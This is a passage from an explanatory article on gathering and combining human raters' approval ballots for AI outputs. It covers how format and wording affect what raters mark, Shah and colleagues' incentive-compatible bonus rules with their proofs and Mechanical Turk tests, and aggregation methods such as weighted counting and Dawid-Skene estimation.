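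The student surveys count against this explanation. Lewis and Sauro reported a difference of only 0.7 points in them, but they divided the average number of marks per question by all 128 options in the three surveys. Dividing by the number of options in each question, about 12.5 on average, gives roughly 33% for the tick lists and 40% for yes/no. This gap of about 7 points is nearly as large as Pew's, even though each question's options appeared together on one page.

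The subject matter may explain more, because people recognise names like Amazon and Walmart at a glance and usually know whether they have used them, so they gain little by stopping early. Four AI outputs make a short list too, but each may run to several paragraphs, and a rater who has found a good one can save several minutes by not reading the rest. The result is also less precise than the near-identical figures suggest, because the margin of error allows for a gap of about 4.5 points either way.

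Most participants preferred tick lists to the yes/no format, by 72% to 13% in the grid survey and 62% to 17% in the other. This could matter a lot to someone who rates outputs all day.

### Marking what is possible or crossing out what is not

In *Elimination and inclusion procedures in judgment*, Yaniv and Schul (1997) asked people to narrow down candidate answers to questions, either by marking the possible ones or by crossing out the impossible ones. Crossing out left significantly larger sets, although both methods should leave the same set. The larger sets were also more accurate, as one would expect if a larger set is more likely to contain the right answer.

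Their explanation is that people use two different cut-offs. Suppose a rater thinks Jupiter has a 50% chance of being the planet with the shortest day, Saturn 35%, Earth 12% and Venus 3%. The rater might mark an answer as possible only if its chance is at least 30%, but cross it out only if its chance is below 5%. When asked to mark answers, this rater marks Jupiter and Saturn. When asked to cross them out, the rater crosses out only Venus, so Earth also remains because its chance falls between the two cut-offs.

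Options in the middle should then be affected most, and Yaniv and Schul (2000), in *Acceptance and Elimination Procedures in Choice*, confirmed this with realistic career decisions. They argue that each instruction implies a different starting point. People who are adding options start with none and need a reason to include each one, while people who are removing options start with all of them and need a reason to exclude each one.

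In *Inclusive and exclusive modes of thinking* (2002), Yaniv, Schul and colleagues asked some people which parties would win seats in parliament in the 1999 Israeli election, and others which parties would fail to. The sets again differed, and the gap was wider among less knowledgeable respondents. This is a problem for approval ballots, whose main purpose is to capture the beliefs of raters with partial knowledge.

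The size of the difference varies a great deal. In *The Effect of Inclusion versus Exclusion on Consideration Set Size* (Lee and Park, 2019), 124 Mechanical Turk workers made a shortlist from 12 hotels. Those who added hotels kept 3.42 on average, while those who removed them kept 7.61. But the workers chose their own method, and indecisive people, who also kept more hotels, were more likely to remove than to add, so some of the gap may reflect who chose which method. *Liberal-conservative differences in inclusion-exclusion strategy choice* (Jasper and Ansted, 2008) found a much smaller gap, 8.15 candidates against 8.40, when 76 students narrowed down 16 candidates for organ transplants, also by a method of their choice. The researchers had told the students roughly how many organs were available, which probably gave both groups a similar target.

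People also find one method more natural than the other, depending on the task. In Heller, Levin and Goransson's *Selection of strategies for narrowing choice options* (2002), about 70% of participants chose to exclude options when a question had a single correct answer. They were less inclined to do so for matters of personal judgment. Crossing out options may therefore suit questions of fact better than questions about which birthday message is acceptable.

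### Wording and layout of a rating screen

The Leuven answer sheet is a good model for a developer who wants to know everything a rater considers possible. The screen would show two buttons beside each output, "could be correct" and "cannot be correct", and the rater would have to press one before moving on. Pew similarly used "Yes, has happened to me" instead of just "Yes", because specific labels make it harder to agree out of habit.

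The extra time should be modest. In the student surveys, yes-or-no questions took roughly one to three seconds longer per option, or about ten seconds at most for four outputs. Any further time would probably be spent reading outputs the rater would otherwise have skipped, which the developer presumably wants. Raters can still press "could be correct" without reading, though. A developer could check for this by including plainly wrong options in gold questions, which are questions whose answers it already knows. If the new layout also raises approvals of those options, raters are giving at least some of the extra approvals without careful thought.

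For questions of fact, the instruction should ask raters to cross out only the answers they are confident are wrong. Raters consider some unlikely answers possible, so the answers left after crossing out are closer to the full set they consider possible than the answers they would mark. The drawback is that each ballot keeps more answers and so does less to narrow them down.

Questions of acceptability have no correct set of answers, so the wording partly decides the result. A rater asked to mark the safe outputs will tend to leave a doubtful one unmarked, and it fails. If the same rater is asked to mark the unsafe outputs, the doubtful one may again go unmarked, but this time it passes. Two labelled buttons avoid giving either verdict by default, and a third button for "undecided" would keep doubtful outputs separate. When Smyth and colleagues added a "neutral" button to a question about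 which university sports teams students supported, it mostly replaced "no" answers, which suggests that undecided students had been pressing "no" because they had no better option.

A developer who prefers the tick list for its speed can shuffle the outputs for each rater, so that the same output doesn't always benefit from being first. Shuffling spreads the missing marks more evenly but doesn't reduce their number. Approval rates from tick lists and separate buttons are therefore not comparable, and a developer who switched from tick lists to buttons halfway through a project could see approvals rise with no change in the outputs.

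## How can raters be paid to mark exactly what they consider possible?

Separate buttons and careful wording make it harder for raters to skip an option, but they don't give raters a reason to think about each one. Pay can give them a reason if the developer already knows the right answers to some of the questions. Shah and colleagues designed a bonus that raters expect to be largest when they mark exactly the options they consider possible. They also proved that any other bonus with this property pays raters who mark everything more than theirs does.

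### Why the usual ways of paying fail

Suppose a rater gets a flat 50 cents for filling in 20 approval ballots. The pay doesn't depend on what the rater marks, so a rater in a hurry can mark every option without reading the questions. Paying only for ballots that include the right answer is worse, because marking every option then guarantees payment, and even a rater who knows the answer earns no more by marking it alone.

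Paying raters for each correct single answer gives them a reason to try, but only to find the option they think most likely. The planet rater, who leant slightly towards Jupiter, earns the most on average by picking it, so the developer never learns that the rater also considered Saturn possible.

The obvious compromise is to pay raters less the more options they mark. The exams at Leuven scored students this way, but the reduction was so large that students who were unsure between two answers but favoured one did better by marking only that one. But if the reduction is too small, raters lose almost nothing by marking every option.

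### Why no payment can reveal every doubt

A payment rule is incentive-compatible if raters expect to earn strictly more from a truthful ballot than from any other. Here, a truthful ballot marks exactly the options that the rater thinks have a nonzero probability of being correct (the support of the rater's belief). Shah and colleagues prove that no payment rule is incentive-compatible under this definition.

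Suppose a question has two options, and the developer pays $1 for marking only the right one, 90 cents for marking both, and nothing for marking only the wrong one. A rater who is 80% sure of option A expects 80 cents from marking A alone and 90 cents from marking both, so they mark both. A rater who is 95% sure expects 95 cents from marking A alone, so they leave B blank despite having some doubt. The developer could pay 99 cents for marking both, but raters who are more than 99% sure, but not certain, would still mark only one option. To get every rater with any doubt to mark both, the developer would have to pay the full $1 for doing so, and then a rater who is certain of A would have no financial reason to leave B blank.

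The general proof has the same structure. Let f(1) be the payment for marking only the right option, f(2) the payment for marking both, and f(−1) the payment for marking only the wrong one. A rater who is certain must earn more by marking one option, so f(1) has to be larger than f(2). A rater who gives the second option a small probability d must earn more by marking both, which requires

d × (f(1) − f(−1)) > f(1) − f(2).

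The right-hand side is a fixed positive amount, while the left-hand side shrinks towards zero as d does. So for any choice of payments, there is some doubt too small to be worth reporting. Adding more questions doesn't help, because a rater could have narrowed this one down to two options and know nothing about the others.

This is why Shah and colleagues make their coarse-belief assumption, that every probability a rater gives an option is either zero or above a fixed minimum, ρ (rho). They assume that the developer knows ρ. With B options, ρ has to be below 1/B, because a rater with no idea which option is correct gives each one a probability of exactly 1/B. With four options, for example, ρ must be below 0.25.

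The paper supports the assumption by citing psychological research on how coarsely people process information, including George Miller's 1956 finding that an average person can distinguish at most about seven levels. But a developer can't determine from that research what value of ρ to use for a particular task.

### A bonus that shrinks with each extra mark

The developer mixes gold questions at random among the others, and raters don't know which ones they are. Everyone gets a guaranteed payment, and the bonus depends only on the gold questions:

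- If the rater left the right option unmarked on any gold question, the whole bonus is lost.
- Otherwise, the bonus shrinks by the fraction ρ for each extra option marked.

If α_min is the guaranteed payment, α_max is the payment for perfect work, and E is the total number of extra options marked on the gold questions, a rater who never left out the right option earns

α_min + (α_max − α_min) × (1 − ρ)^E.

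With ρ = 0.1, a rater keeps 90% of the bonus after one extra mark, 81% after two and 72.9% after three. The table shows what two raters with different beliefs can expect to earn from one gold question with four options. Each rater marks options in order, starting with the one they consider most likely.

| Options marked | Share of bonus kept if the right one is marked | Expected share, beliefs 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | Expected share, beliefs 0.7, 0.25, 0.05, 0 |
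|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | **0.5** × 1 = 0.5 | **0.7** × 1 = 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | **0.8** × 0.9 = 0.72 | **0.95** × 0.9 = 0.855 |
| 3 | 0.81 | **1** × 0.81 = 0.81 | **1** × 0.81 = 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.729 | **1** × 0.729 = 0.729 | **1** × 0.729 = 0.729 |

The numbers in bold are the chances that the right option is among those marked. The rater in the third column earns most by marking three options, which are exactly the ones they consider possible. The rater in the last column earns most by marking two options and leaving out the one with a 5% chance. This rater's beliefs violate the coarse-belief assumption, because 5% is above zero but below ρ.

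The payment still works in a predictable way when the assumption fails. Suppose a rater has marked options with a total probability of S and is considering another with probability p. Marking it raises the chance of keeping the bonus from S to S + p, but multiplies the bonus by 1 − ρ. The mark is worth making if (S + p)(1 − ρ) is larger than S, which is the same as

p / (S + p) > ρ.

So raters should mark options from most to least likely, as long as each new option makes up more than a fraction ρ of the total probability marked, including its own. In the last column, the second option makes up 0.25/0.95, or 26%, of that total, and the third only 5%.

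Because the rule depends on relative belief, it can give odd results when there are many options. Suppose a rater sees a text in an unfamiliar script and gives one of eight languages a 37% chance and the other seven 9% each. With ρ = 0.1, the rater earns most by marking the favourite and any five of the others. A sixth would make up 0.09/0.91 of the marked languages' total probability, just under 10%. The rater therefore leaves out two languages they consider as likely as five of those marked, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the rater had ruled them out.

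### Why truthful ballots earn the most

The proof that the bonus is incentive-compatible under the coarse-belief assumption starts with one gold question. A rater who considers m options possible and marks exactly those is certain that the right answer is among them, and so is certain of a share of (1 − ρ)^(m−1).

Each additional mark reduces this share without improving the rater's chances. Replacing a possible option with an impossible one doesn't change the number of marks, but it lowers the chance of keeping the bonus.

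A rater also expects to earn less by leaving out possible options. Leaving out k of them avoids k reductions in the share, but it lowers the probability of being paid by more than kρ, since each option has a probability above ρ. The expected share is then less than (1 − kρ)(1 − ρ)^(m−k−1). By a standard inequality, 1 − kρ is never larger than (1 − ρ)^k, so the expected share is less than the truthful share.

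With several gold questions, the developer multiplies the shares. If the rater's beliefs about different questions are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, so the rater does best by maximising each expected value separately. The rater doesn't know which questions are gold, but the best ballot for any question is the same whichever ones the developer checks.

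### Paying as little as possible for full ballots

A developer could also give raters their average share over the gold questions instead of multiplying the shares. Truthful ballots would still earn the most. The difference is in how much the developer pays raters who mark everything. With four options and ρ = 0.1, such a rater would always get 72.9% of the bonus under averaging. Under multiplication, the amount falls quickly as the developer adds gold questions:

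| Gold questions | ρ = 0.04 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 54% | 21% | 4% |
| 10 | 29% | 4% | 0.1% |

Among incentive-compatible rules that pay the same for perfect work, Shah and colleagues call a rule frugal if no other pays less for full ballots on every gold question. They prove that their rule is the only frugal one, since all the others pay strictly more for those ballots.

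The payment can't be lower because raters must have no incentive to leave out unlikely options that they still consider possible. A rater who gives one option a probability just above ρ and splits the rest evenly among several others could leave out the unlikely option and still be right with a probability of almost 1 − ρ. To get the truthful ballot, the developer must therefore pay at least 1 − ρ times as much for it as for the ballot with one fewer mark. Repeating this step from one mark up to all B gives a minimum of (1 − ρ)^(B−1) for each gold question, or 0.729 in the example. The shrinking bonus pays exactly this minimum. Any other rule that does so must also multiply the payment by exactly 1 − ρ at each step, and the rest of the proof shows that all its other payments must match those of the shrinking bonus too.

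Shah's doctoral thesis, *Learning From People* (2017), shows that if every question is a gold question, no other incentive-compatible rule pays less than the shrinking bonus for any pattern of answers, including full ballots. That case doesn't arise in practice, because a developer who knew all the answers wouldn't need raters. The thesis also measures quality by the number of gold questions on which the rater marked only the right option, and shows that a rule that pays the same as the shrinking bonus for good work can't pay less than it for slightly worse work.

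The rule that a single missed answer forfeits the entire bonus follows from a much milder condition, which Shah and colleagues call the no-free-lunch axiom. The axiom requires that raters get no bonus if they attempted at least one gold question and got every attempted one wrong, where attempting a question means marking fewer than all its options. This would rarely happen, even with careless raters. Shah calculates that someone who marks half the options at random has only a 1 in 2^G chance of triggering the axiom with G gold questions, or about 3% with five.

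Without assuming coarse beliefs, Shah and colleagues prove that the shrinking bonus is the only rule that satisfies this axiom and gives raters a reason to follow the relative-belief rule. The key step concerns a rater who is exactly undecided about adding one more mark. Both ballots must pay this rater the same on average, so the payment for the longer ballot must equal 1 − ρ times the payment for the shorter ballot if the shorter ballot contains the right option, plus ρ times its payment if it doesn't.

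Suppose there are two gold questions, and a rater gets the first wrong and marks all four options on the second. By the axiom, the bonus is zero. This bonus is a weighted average of what the rater would have earned by marking three options on the second question and being right, and by marking three and being wrong. Neither amount can be negative, so both must be zero. The same argument then applies to two marks and to one. A rater who gets the first question wrong therefore earns no bonus, even by marking only the correct option on the second.

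### A rule with a fixed cut-off

A developer may prefer a rule that treats equally likely options alike. Shah and colleagues' second rule gives raters a reason to mark every option whose probability they put above a fixed cut-off, σ (sigma), and it doesn't assume that raters' beliefs are coarse. On each gold question, the rater scores σ for every option they leave unmarked, plus 1 if they mark the right option. The developer averages the scores and scales the result so that perfect work earns the full bonus.

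Marking an option with probability p adds p to the expected score and gives up σ, so it raises the expected score whenever p is larger than σ, whatever else the rater marks. With four options, a cut-off of 0.1 and beliefs of 0.7, 0.25, 0.05 and 0, the expected scores for one to four marks are 1.0, 1.15, 1.1 and 1.0, so the rater marks two, as before. But the rater with a 37% favourite among eight languages would now mark only the favourite, because the others all fall below 10%.

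Shah and colleagues analyse the rule for questions with at least three options and a cut-off σ below one half. If σ is at least 1/B, the developer has to accept empty ballots from raters with no idea. The developer also limits each ballot to the number of options that could all be above the cut-off at once, which is two for a cut-off of 0.4. With one gold question, every incentive-compatible rule for the same cut-off is this rule with a constant added or the payments rescaled. No rule can determine whether raters mark an option exactly at the cut-off. Marking must raise a rater's expected pay when their confidence in the option is slightly above the cut-off and lower it when their confidence is slightly below, so at the cut-off both choices have the same expected pay.

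The averaged version pays raters well even if they mark every option, so the thesis focuses on a multiplied version, in which the developer subtracts σ from each question's score and multiplies the results. The table compares the three rules for five gold questions with four options each, using 0.1 for both ρ and σ.

| Rater's ballots on the gold questions | Shrinking bonus | Cut-off rule, averaged | Cut-off rule, multiplied |
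|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right option each time | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The right option and one other each time | 59% | 92% | 65% |
| Every option each time | 21% | 77% | 24% |
| Only the right option four times, one wrong option once | 0% | 85% | 17% |

The multiplied cut-off rule looks like the best compromise, since it pays little for full ballots and still pays something after one mistake. Shah and colleagues conjecture that it has other attractive properties, but they haven't proved that it is the best or only choice when there are several gold questions. They treat the cut-off rule as a side question in the 2015 paper, but in the 2020 journal version they present the work as offering two payment rules.

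### What happened on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues tried the shrinking bonus in three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with more than 200 workers. Workers identified the language of a text, the animal in a picture or the texture in a picture, such as sand, brick or cloth. All of them were guaranteed 10 cents and could earn a bonus. The researchers assigned each worker at random to one of four conditions:

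| Response format | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Forced single choice | a fixed amount for each correct answer |
| One option or skip | shrinks with each skipped question, lost after any wrong answer |
| Approval ballot | fixed, whatever the worker marks |
| Approval ballot | the shrinking bonus |

Workers read detailed instructions and went through several examples before they started. More than 40% of responses marked two or three options, which Shah and colleagues take as a sign that workers understood approval ballots. When asked for comments that would not affect their pay, workers were mostly neutral about the task. Some were positive, and none complained about the ballot or the bonus.

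The most direct test of the payment rule compares the two groups that used approval ballots. For each response, the researchers recorded the number of options marked and whether the correct one was among them. They used Hotelling's T-squared test, which checks whether two groups differ in the averages of several measures at once. The groups differed significantly in all three experiments, with p-values of 0.0004 for languages, 0.000025 for textures and 0.0062 for animals.

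The bonus therefore appears to have changed what people marked. The test doesn't show whether workers marked more or fewer options, or whether the change was large enough to matter to a developer. The p-values may also be too small because the researchers treated every response as independent. Answers from one person tend to be alike, since some people habitually mark more options than others. The researchers also didn't measure workers' beliefs independently, so they couldn't check whether the ballots matched what workers considered possible.

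Shah and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion in the conference paper, which covers only the language and texture tasks. They report that approval ballots with the shrinking bonus turned a significant fraction of incorrect answers into "correct partial information" at little or no extra cost. They omit this claim from the later version, which covers all three tasks, and report the tests instead. The claim is hard to interpret because longer ballots contain the right answer more often even if the extra marks are guesses. A worker who marks three of six textures at random will include the right one half the time, compared with one time in six for a single guess.

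A developer would want to know whether several workers' combined approval ballots identify the right answer more often than the same number of single choices. Shah and colleagues left that question to future work, though Allouche, Lang and Yger later used the ballots to compare rules for combining them. Shah and colleagues call their experiments preliminary because workers may need months to get used to a new way of being paid, and small changes to the wording or layout could affect what they do.

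### Choosing ρ and the number of gold questions

A developer can't simply ask raters for the smallest probability they distinguish from zero because, as Shah and colleagues note, the numbers people give are often noisier than their beliefs and inconsistent with them. If the developer sets ρ too high, raters will leave out options they consider possible. A very low ρ recovers more of these options but gives raters little reason to be precise. With ρ = 0.04, the rater with beliefs of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 does best by marking all three options, but marking the third adds only 1% of the bonus to the expected payment. On a bonus of 20 cents, that is a fifth of a cent, which hardly pays for the time to consider the third option.

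Adding gold questions reduces the pay for full ballots, but it also makes careful raters' bonuses depend more on luck. A rater whose ballots contain the right answer 90% of the time has a 73% chance of keeping some of the bonus with three gold questions, but only 35% with ten. Shah and colleagues suggest that the rule could attract experts by paying them much more than mediocre workers. It could also put off good raters who have lost a bonus over one mistake.

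Both calculations assume that raters care only about their average earnings. Many people prefer a smaller, safer payment, so they have a reason to mark extra options as insurance even though each one shrinks the bonus. A rater whose satisfaction rises with the square root of the bonus would act as if ρ were about 0.05 instead of 0.1, and would mark an option with an 8% chance of being correct, which a rater who cared only about average earnings would leave out. Shah and colleagues show that the developer can correct for this by adjusting the payments. In the square-root case, the developer would square the share of the bonus that raters keep, so one extra mark would leave 81% instead of 90%. This correction requires knowing how each rater values money, which is even harder to measure than ρ.

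### Related questions and shared doubts

The multiplied rules also require a rater's beliefs about different questions to be independent. Suppose two gold questions show texts that are obviously in the same language, and a rater thinks there is an 85% chance it is Hindi and a 15% chance it is Marathi. With ρ = 0.1, marking both languages on both questions guarantees 81% of the bonus. Marking only Hindi on both gives an 85% chance of the whole bonus, because the two answers will be right or wrong together, so the rater expects to earn more by hiding the doubt. If the two texts were unrelated, the chance of being right both times would be 72%, and the truthful ballots would earn more.

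Raters of AI outputs could easily face this problem, for example when several chatbot answers depend on the same fact or when an ambiguous instruction applies to the whole task. A developer can reduce it by choosing gold questions on unrelated subjects. Averaging the scores removes it, because a rater's average score doesn't depend on whether the mistakes happen together, but this requires paying more for full ballots.

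### Where the gold answers come from

According to the thesis, developers usually get gold answers from experts, who are expensive, or by combining the answers of many ordinary workers. If 2% of these answers are wrong and the shrinking bonus depends on ten gold questions, about 18% of raters who answer every question perfectly will lose the whole bonus. Under an averaged rule, each of them would lose only part of it.

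The theorems also require each gold question to have exactly one correct option. If two of four programs run without error and a rater marks both, the shrinking bonus treats the second mark as an extra and takes away 10%, even though the rater was right. A rater who is sure that both run would earn more by marking only one. The averaged cut-off rule is easier to adapt. If a rater scores 1 for each working program marked and σ for each program left unmarked, the rater still does best by marking every program whose chance of working is above σ, though the developer would have to check all four programs in every gold question.

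Neither approach works when raters are asked to mark every acceptable birthday message, because there is no correct answer to check against. A developer could declare some messages acceptable and pay raters for agreeing, but raters would have a reason to report the developer's taste instead of their own. Shah and colleagues mention methods that don't need gold questions, often by asking workers to predict one another's responses, but these generally have weaker guarantees. The shrinking bonus and the cut-off rule are therefore best suited to questions such as which planet has the shortest day, where a developer can look up some of the answers in advance.

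## How should many raters' approvals be combined?

After raters mark the options they consider possible, the developer needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns their ballots into one answer. The simplest rule chooses the option with the most approvals. This rule gives each approval the same weight whether the rater marked one option or five, and it ignores which options each rater marked together. How much this matters depends on how raters make mistakes.

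### When counting finds the right answer

*The Epistemic View of Belief Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) extends Condorcet's jury theorem to approval ballots. Suppose raters decide independently, and each approves the right answer with probability p and any given wrong answer with probability at most q. If p is larger than q, the chance that the right answer gets the most approvals approaches 100% as the number of raters grows. With enough raters, the right answer will almost certainly win even if each rater approves it only 20% of the time and each wrong answer 15% of the time. But raters who approve every option don't help, because p and q are then both 1.

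The gap between p and q largely determines how many raters the developer needs. In simulations with 128 options, raters approved the right one 90% of the time. A success rate above 90% took about 40 raters when they approved each wrong option 60% of the time, 230 raters at 80%, and 800 at 85%.

In a smaller group, the most-approved option may not be the one most likely to be right. Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, studied when the two are the same. (This is Nisarg Shah, not the Nihar Shah who worked on the payment rules.) In their model, the options have a true order from best to worst. Each rater has a noisy version of this order and approves its top k options, with the same k for everyone.

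The noise follows the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the ranking's distance from the true order and φ (phi) is between 0 and 1. Raters almost always have the true order in mind when φ is close to 0, and every order is equally likely when φ is 1.

The result depends on how one measures distance. The Kendall tau distance counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite order. With this distance, counting is optimal for every set of ballots and every noise level. Procaccia and Shah also tried four other common distances, and for each one they found ballots where counting falls short. In one example, five raters each approve two of four options:

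- B and C
- B and C
- A and D
- A and B
- A and C

A, B and C have three approvals each, so counting approvals leaves them tied. But if the distance between two rankings is the number of positions at which they differ (the Hamming distance) and φ is 0.5, B and C each have about a 32% chance of being the best option, A has 29% and D has 7%.

The difference comes from which options appear together on ballots. If B and C are the true top two, two ballots are perfect, two are half right and one is completely wrong. If A and B are the true top two, one ballot is perfect and four are half right. Under this noise model, getting one perfect ballot and one completely wrong one is more likely than getting two half-right ones, so the ballots favour B and C.

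Here the better rule only breaks a tie. For three of the four distances, including the one used here, Procaccia and Shah prove that when the noise is very low or very high, the option most likely to be best is always among the most approved. For the fourth, they found seven ballots for which counting approvals picks the wrong option when the noise is very low.

Procaccia and Shah also tested counting approvals on Mechanical Turk workers' rankings of four images by number of dots, or four puzzle positions by distance from the solution. They treated the top two options in each ranking as an approval ballot. They compared counting with a rule that had learned from 90% of the data how often workers approve each pair of options. The learned rule was more accurate, but by at most 4.5%, and few developers would collect so much training data for that gain.

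### Fixed and varied ballot sizes

Counting approvals works less well if the developer wants a full ranking of many options. Caragiannis and Micha (2017), in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, used the Mallows model with the Kendall tau distance to prove that if every rater approves the same number of options, the number of raters needed grows exponentially with the number of options.

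Suppose there are 50 options and each rater approves five. If raters made no mistakes, they would all hand in the same ballot, and the developer would learn nothing about the order within the top five or among the other 45. Mistakes help a little because they sometimes lead a rater to approve only one of two options from the same group, but raters almost never approve either of the two worst options. If raters put neighbouring options in the right order 75% of the time, the developer would need at least 70 billion raters to have a 75% chance of recovering the full order.

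The solution is to ask different raters for different numbers of approvals. Raters who approve one option help identify the best, those who approve two help identify the second best, and so on. If the developer picks each rater's number at random, the number of raters needed grows only polynomially with the number of options. In Caragiannis and Micha's simulations with 50 options and the same noise level, 800 raters were enough to recover the full order 90% of the time. *Who is in Your Top Three?* (2019) contains an example in which mixing ballot sizes also speeds up the search when the goal is to find only the best few options.

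The exponential growth hardly matters for a task with four outputs. Assigning ballot sizes also prevents raters from showing how much they know by choosing how many options to mark.

### Giving small ballots more weight

When raters choose how many options to approve, the number they approve is evidence of how much they know. Allouche and colleagues give the example of listeners trying to identify the language of a speech. A listener who marks Arabic and Hebrew probably knows more than one who marks Arabic, Hebrew, Persian and Turkish, so the first ballot should arguably have more weight. Allouche and colleagues derive a weight that the developer can calculate from a single ballot.

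Suppose a question has m options, one of which is right. A rater with reliability p approves the right option with probability p, and leaves each wrong option unmarked with the same probability. The expected number of marks is then

p + (m − 1)(1 − p) = (m − 1) − (m − 2)p.

The p at the start is for the right option. The rest is for the m − 1 wrong options, each of which the rater marks by mistake with probability 1 − p. Replacing the expected number of marks with the actual number and solving for p gives an estimate of the rater's reliability:

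p = (m − 1 − ballot size) / (m − 2).

The developer then turns this estimate into a weight. Suppose a ballot includes option A but not option B. The rater was correct about both options if A is right and wrong about both if B is right, so the ballot is (p/(1 − p))² times as likely if A is right as if B is right. When raters are independent, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The developer can give each ballot the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), known as the log-odds of p, and choose the option with the highest total. The weight omits the square because it would only double every weight, which doesn't change the winner.

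The table shows the weights for a question with six options, along with a simpler rule that Allouche and colleagues also tested:

| Options marked | Estimated reliability | Log-odds weight | Simpler weight (1/size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | infinite, so capped | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | minus infinity, so capped | 0.2 |

The weight of a one-mark ballot depends heavily on the cap on p in the first row. If the developer limits p to 0.99, the ballot weighs 4.6, about as much as four two-mark ballots. If the limit is 0.999, it weighs as much as six two-mark ballots.

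Under the log-odds rule, a ballot with four marks counts against the options it approves, so an option that one rater ruled out can win. Suppose one rater has ruled out E and F, and another has ruled out C and D. Only A and B are still possible for both, and counting approvals puts them first with two each. The log-odds rule gives A and B −2.2 each and the other four options −1.1 each, so one of those four wins.

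The problem comes from using one number for two kinds of mistake, marking wrong options and missing the right one. Under the model, a long ballot is a sign that the rater often marks wrong options and therefore often misses the right one too. The model implies that raters who mark four of six options include the right one only 18% of the time, whereas random marking would include it 67% of the time. Still, when Allouche and colleagues kept p above 0.5, which removes the negative weights, the rule became less accurate in their experiments.

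The simpler rule has no negative weights. Each rater in effect has one vote and divides it equally among the options they mark.

### Tests on real ballots

Allouche and colleagues tested both rules on the ballots from Shah and colleagues' payment experiments. The ballots covered 16 pictures of animals and 16 of textures, with six options each, and 25 language questions with eight options each. For each group size, they drew 25 random groups of raters and compared the answers each rule produced with the correct ones.

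| Task | 1/size compared with counting | Log-odds compared with counting |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | slightly better | clearly better, mainly in larger groups |
| Languages | slightly better | clearly better, mainly in larger groups |
| Textures | slightly better | no better; about equal in larger groups |

The 1/size rule helped most in small groups. Allouche and colleagues suggest that the log-odds rule may have done poorly on textures because a single ballot gives a poor estimate of a rater's reliability.

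They also checked the idea behind the weights, that smaller ballots are more reliable. For each ballot size, they calculated the chance of finding the right answer by picking one of the rater's marks at random. This chance fell as ballots got longer in all three tasks, which they take as confirmation. But some decline was almost inevitable, because a random pick from a two-mark ballot can be right at most 50% of the time. If single marks are right 70% of the time, the chance has to fall.

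A developer who has gold questions can measure how reliable each ballot size is. If ballots with k marks include the right answer a share s of the time, the same likelihood argument gives them a weight of

ln( s/(1 − s) × (m − k)/k ).

This weighting assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. Random marking gets a weight of zero, as it should. Suppose there are six options, single marks are right 70% of the time, and two-mark ballots include the right answer 95% of the time. Two-mark ballots then deserve more weight (3.6) than single marks (2.5).

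### Confident raters who are wrong

Allouche and colleagues say their rules may fail if raters untruthfully mark a single option when they have no idea of the answer, or if a large enough group of non-experts is overconfident while the experts are unsure.

For example, suppose B is the right answer to a question with six options. Four experts know that the answer is B or a similar option, so two mark B and C, and two mark B and D. Three non-experts are sure the answer is A and mark only A.

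| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 3 | 4 | B |
| 1/size | 3 | 2 | A |
| Log-odds, with p capped at 0.99 | 13.8 | 4.4 | A |

Giving small ballots more weight lets the overconfident minority outvote the experts. The shrinking bonus would discourage raters from marking only one option when they don't know the answer, since they would probably lose the whole bonus. But it wouldn't change the ballots of the overconfident raters, who believe they are marking the only possible answer.

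### Learning which raters to trust

If each rater answers many questions, the developer can estimate reliability from their record instead of from the size of one ballot. Gold questions are the most direct way to do this. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed that it is also possible without knowing any of the true answers. Their application was medical records, where observers may disagree about a patient and nobody knows who is right. In outline, the method works as follows:

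1. Choose provisional answers, for instance by counting votes.
2. Compare each rater's responses with the provisional answers to estimate how often that rater makes each kind of mistake.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Dawid and Skene's own version keeps a probability for every possible answer at each step instead of settling on one.

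Estimating each kind of mistake separately can make the combined judgment much more accurate. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates raters who wrongly reject items more often than they wrongly accept them. With three raters per item, majority vote was right 79.4% of the time, and so was a rule that gave each rater a single reliability weight. Dawid and Skene's method was right 88.1% of the time. Two of the twelve simulated raters were wrong more often than right, which probably accounts for part of the gain. In a separate simulation without such raters, the method's advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

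Approval ballots are likely to have the same imbalance, since people filling in tick lists often leave out options they would have accepted if asked about each one. Allouche, Lang and Yger (2022), in *Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic*, therefore estimate two numbers for each rater: p, the probability of approving a correct option, and q, the probability of approving an incorrect one. The rater's weight is

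ln( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ).

A rater who typically marks four of six options but includes the right one 98% of the time has a p of 0.98 and a q of 0.6. This rater's weight is 3.5, whereas the estimate from a single four-mark ballot was −1.1. The developer now has evidence that the rater is cautious rather than careless.

### When several options are correct

The two-number method also works for questions with several correct options, such as which of four programs run without error. The developer then has to decide how many approvals an option needs, as well as which option has the most. Under the model, an option that is as likely as not to be correct beforehand should be accepted if its total weight is above the sum of ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) over all raters. With ten identical raters, this works out as follows:

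| Raters' habits | p | q | Approvals needed out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Generous | 0.9 | 0.6 | 8 |

A fixed 50% cut-off is right only if raters miss correct options as often as they approve incorrect ones. With the strict raters in the table, it would reject options that are probably correct.

The developer may also know roughly how many options are correct. If at most two options can be correct but three pass the threshold, the method keeps the two with the highest scores. If at least one must be correct but none passes, it keeps the option with the highest score.

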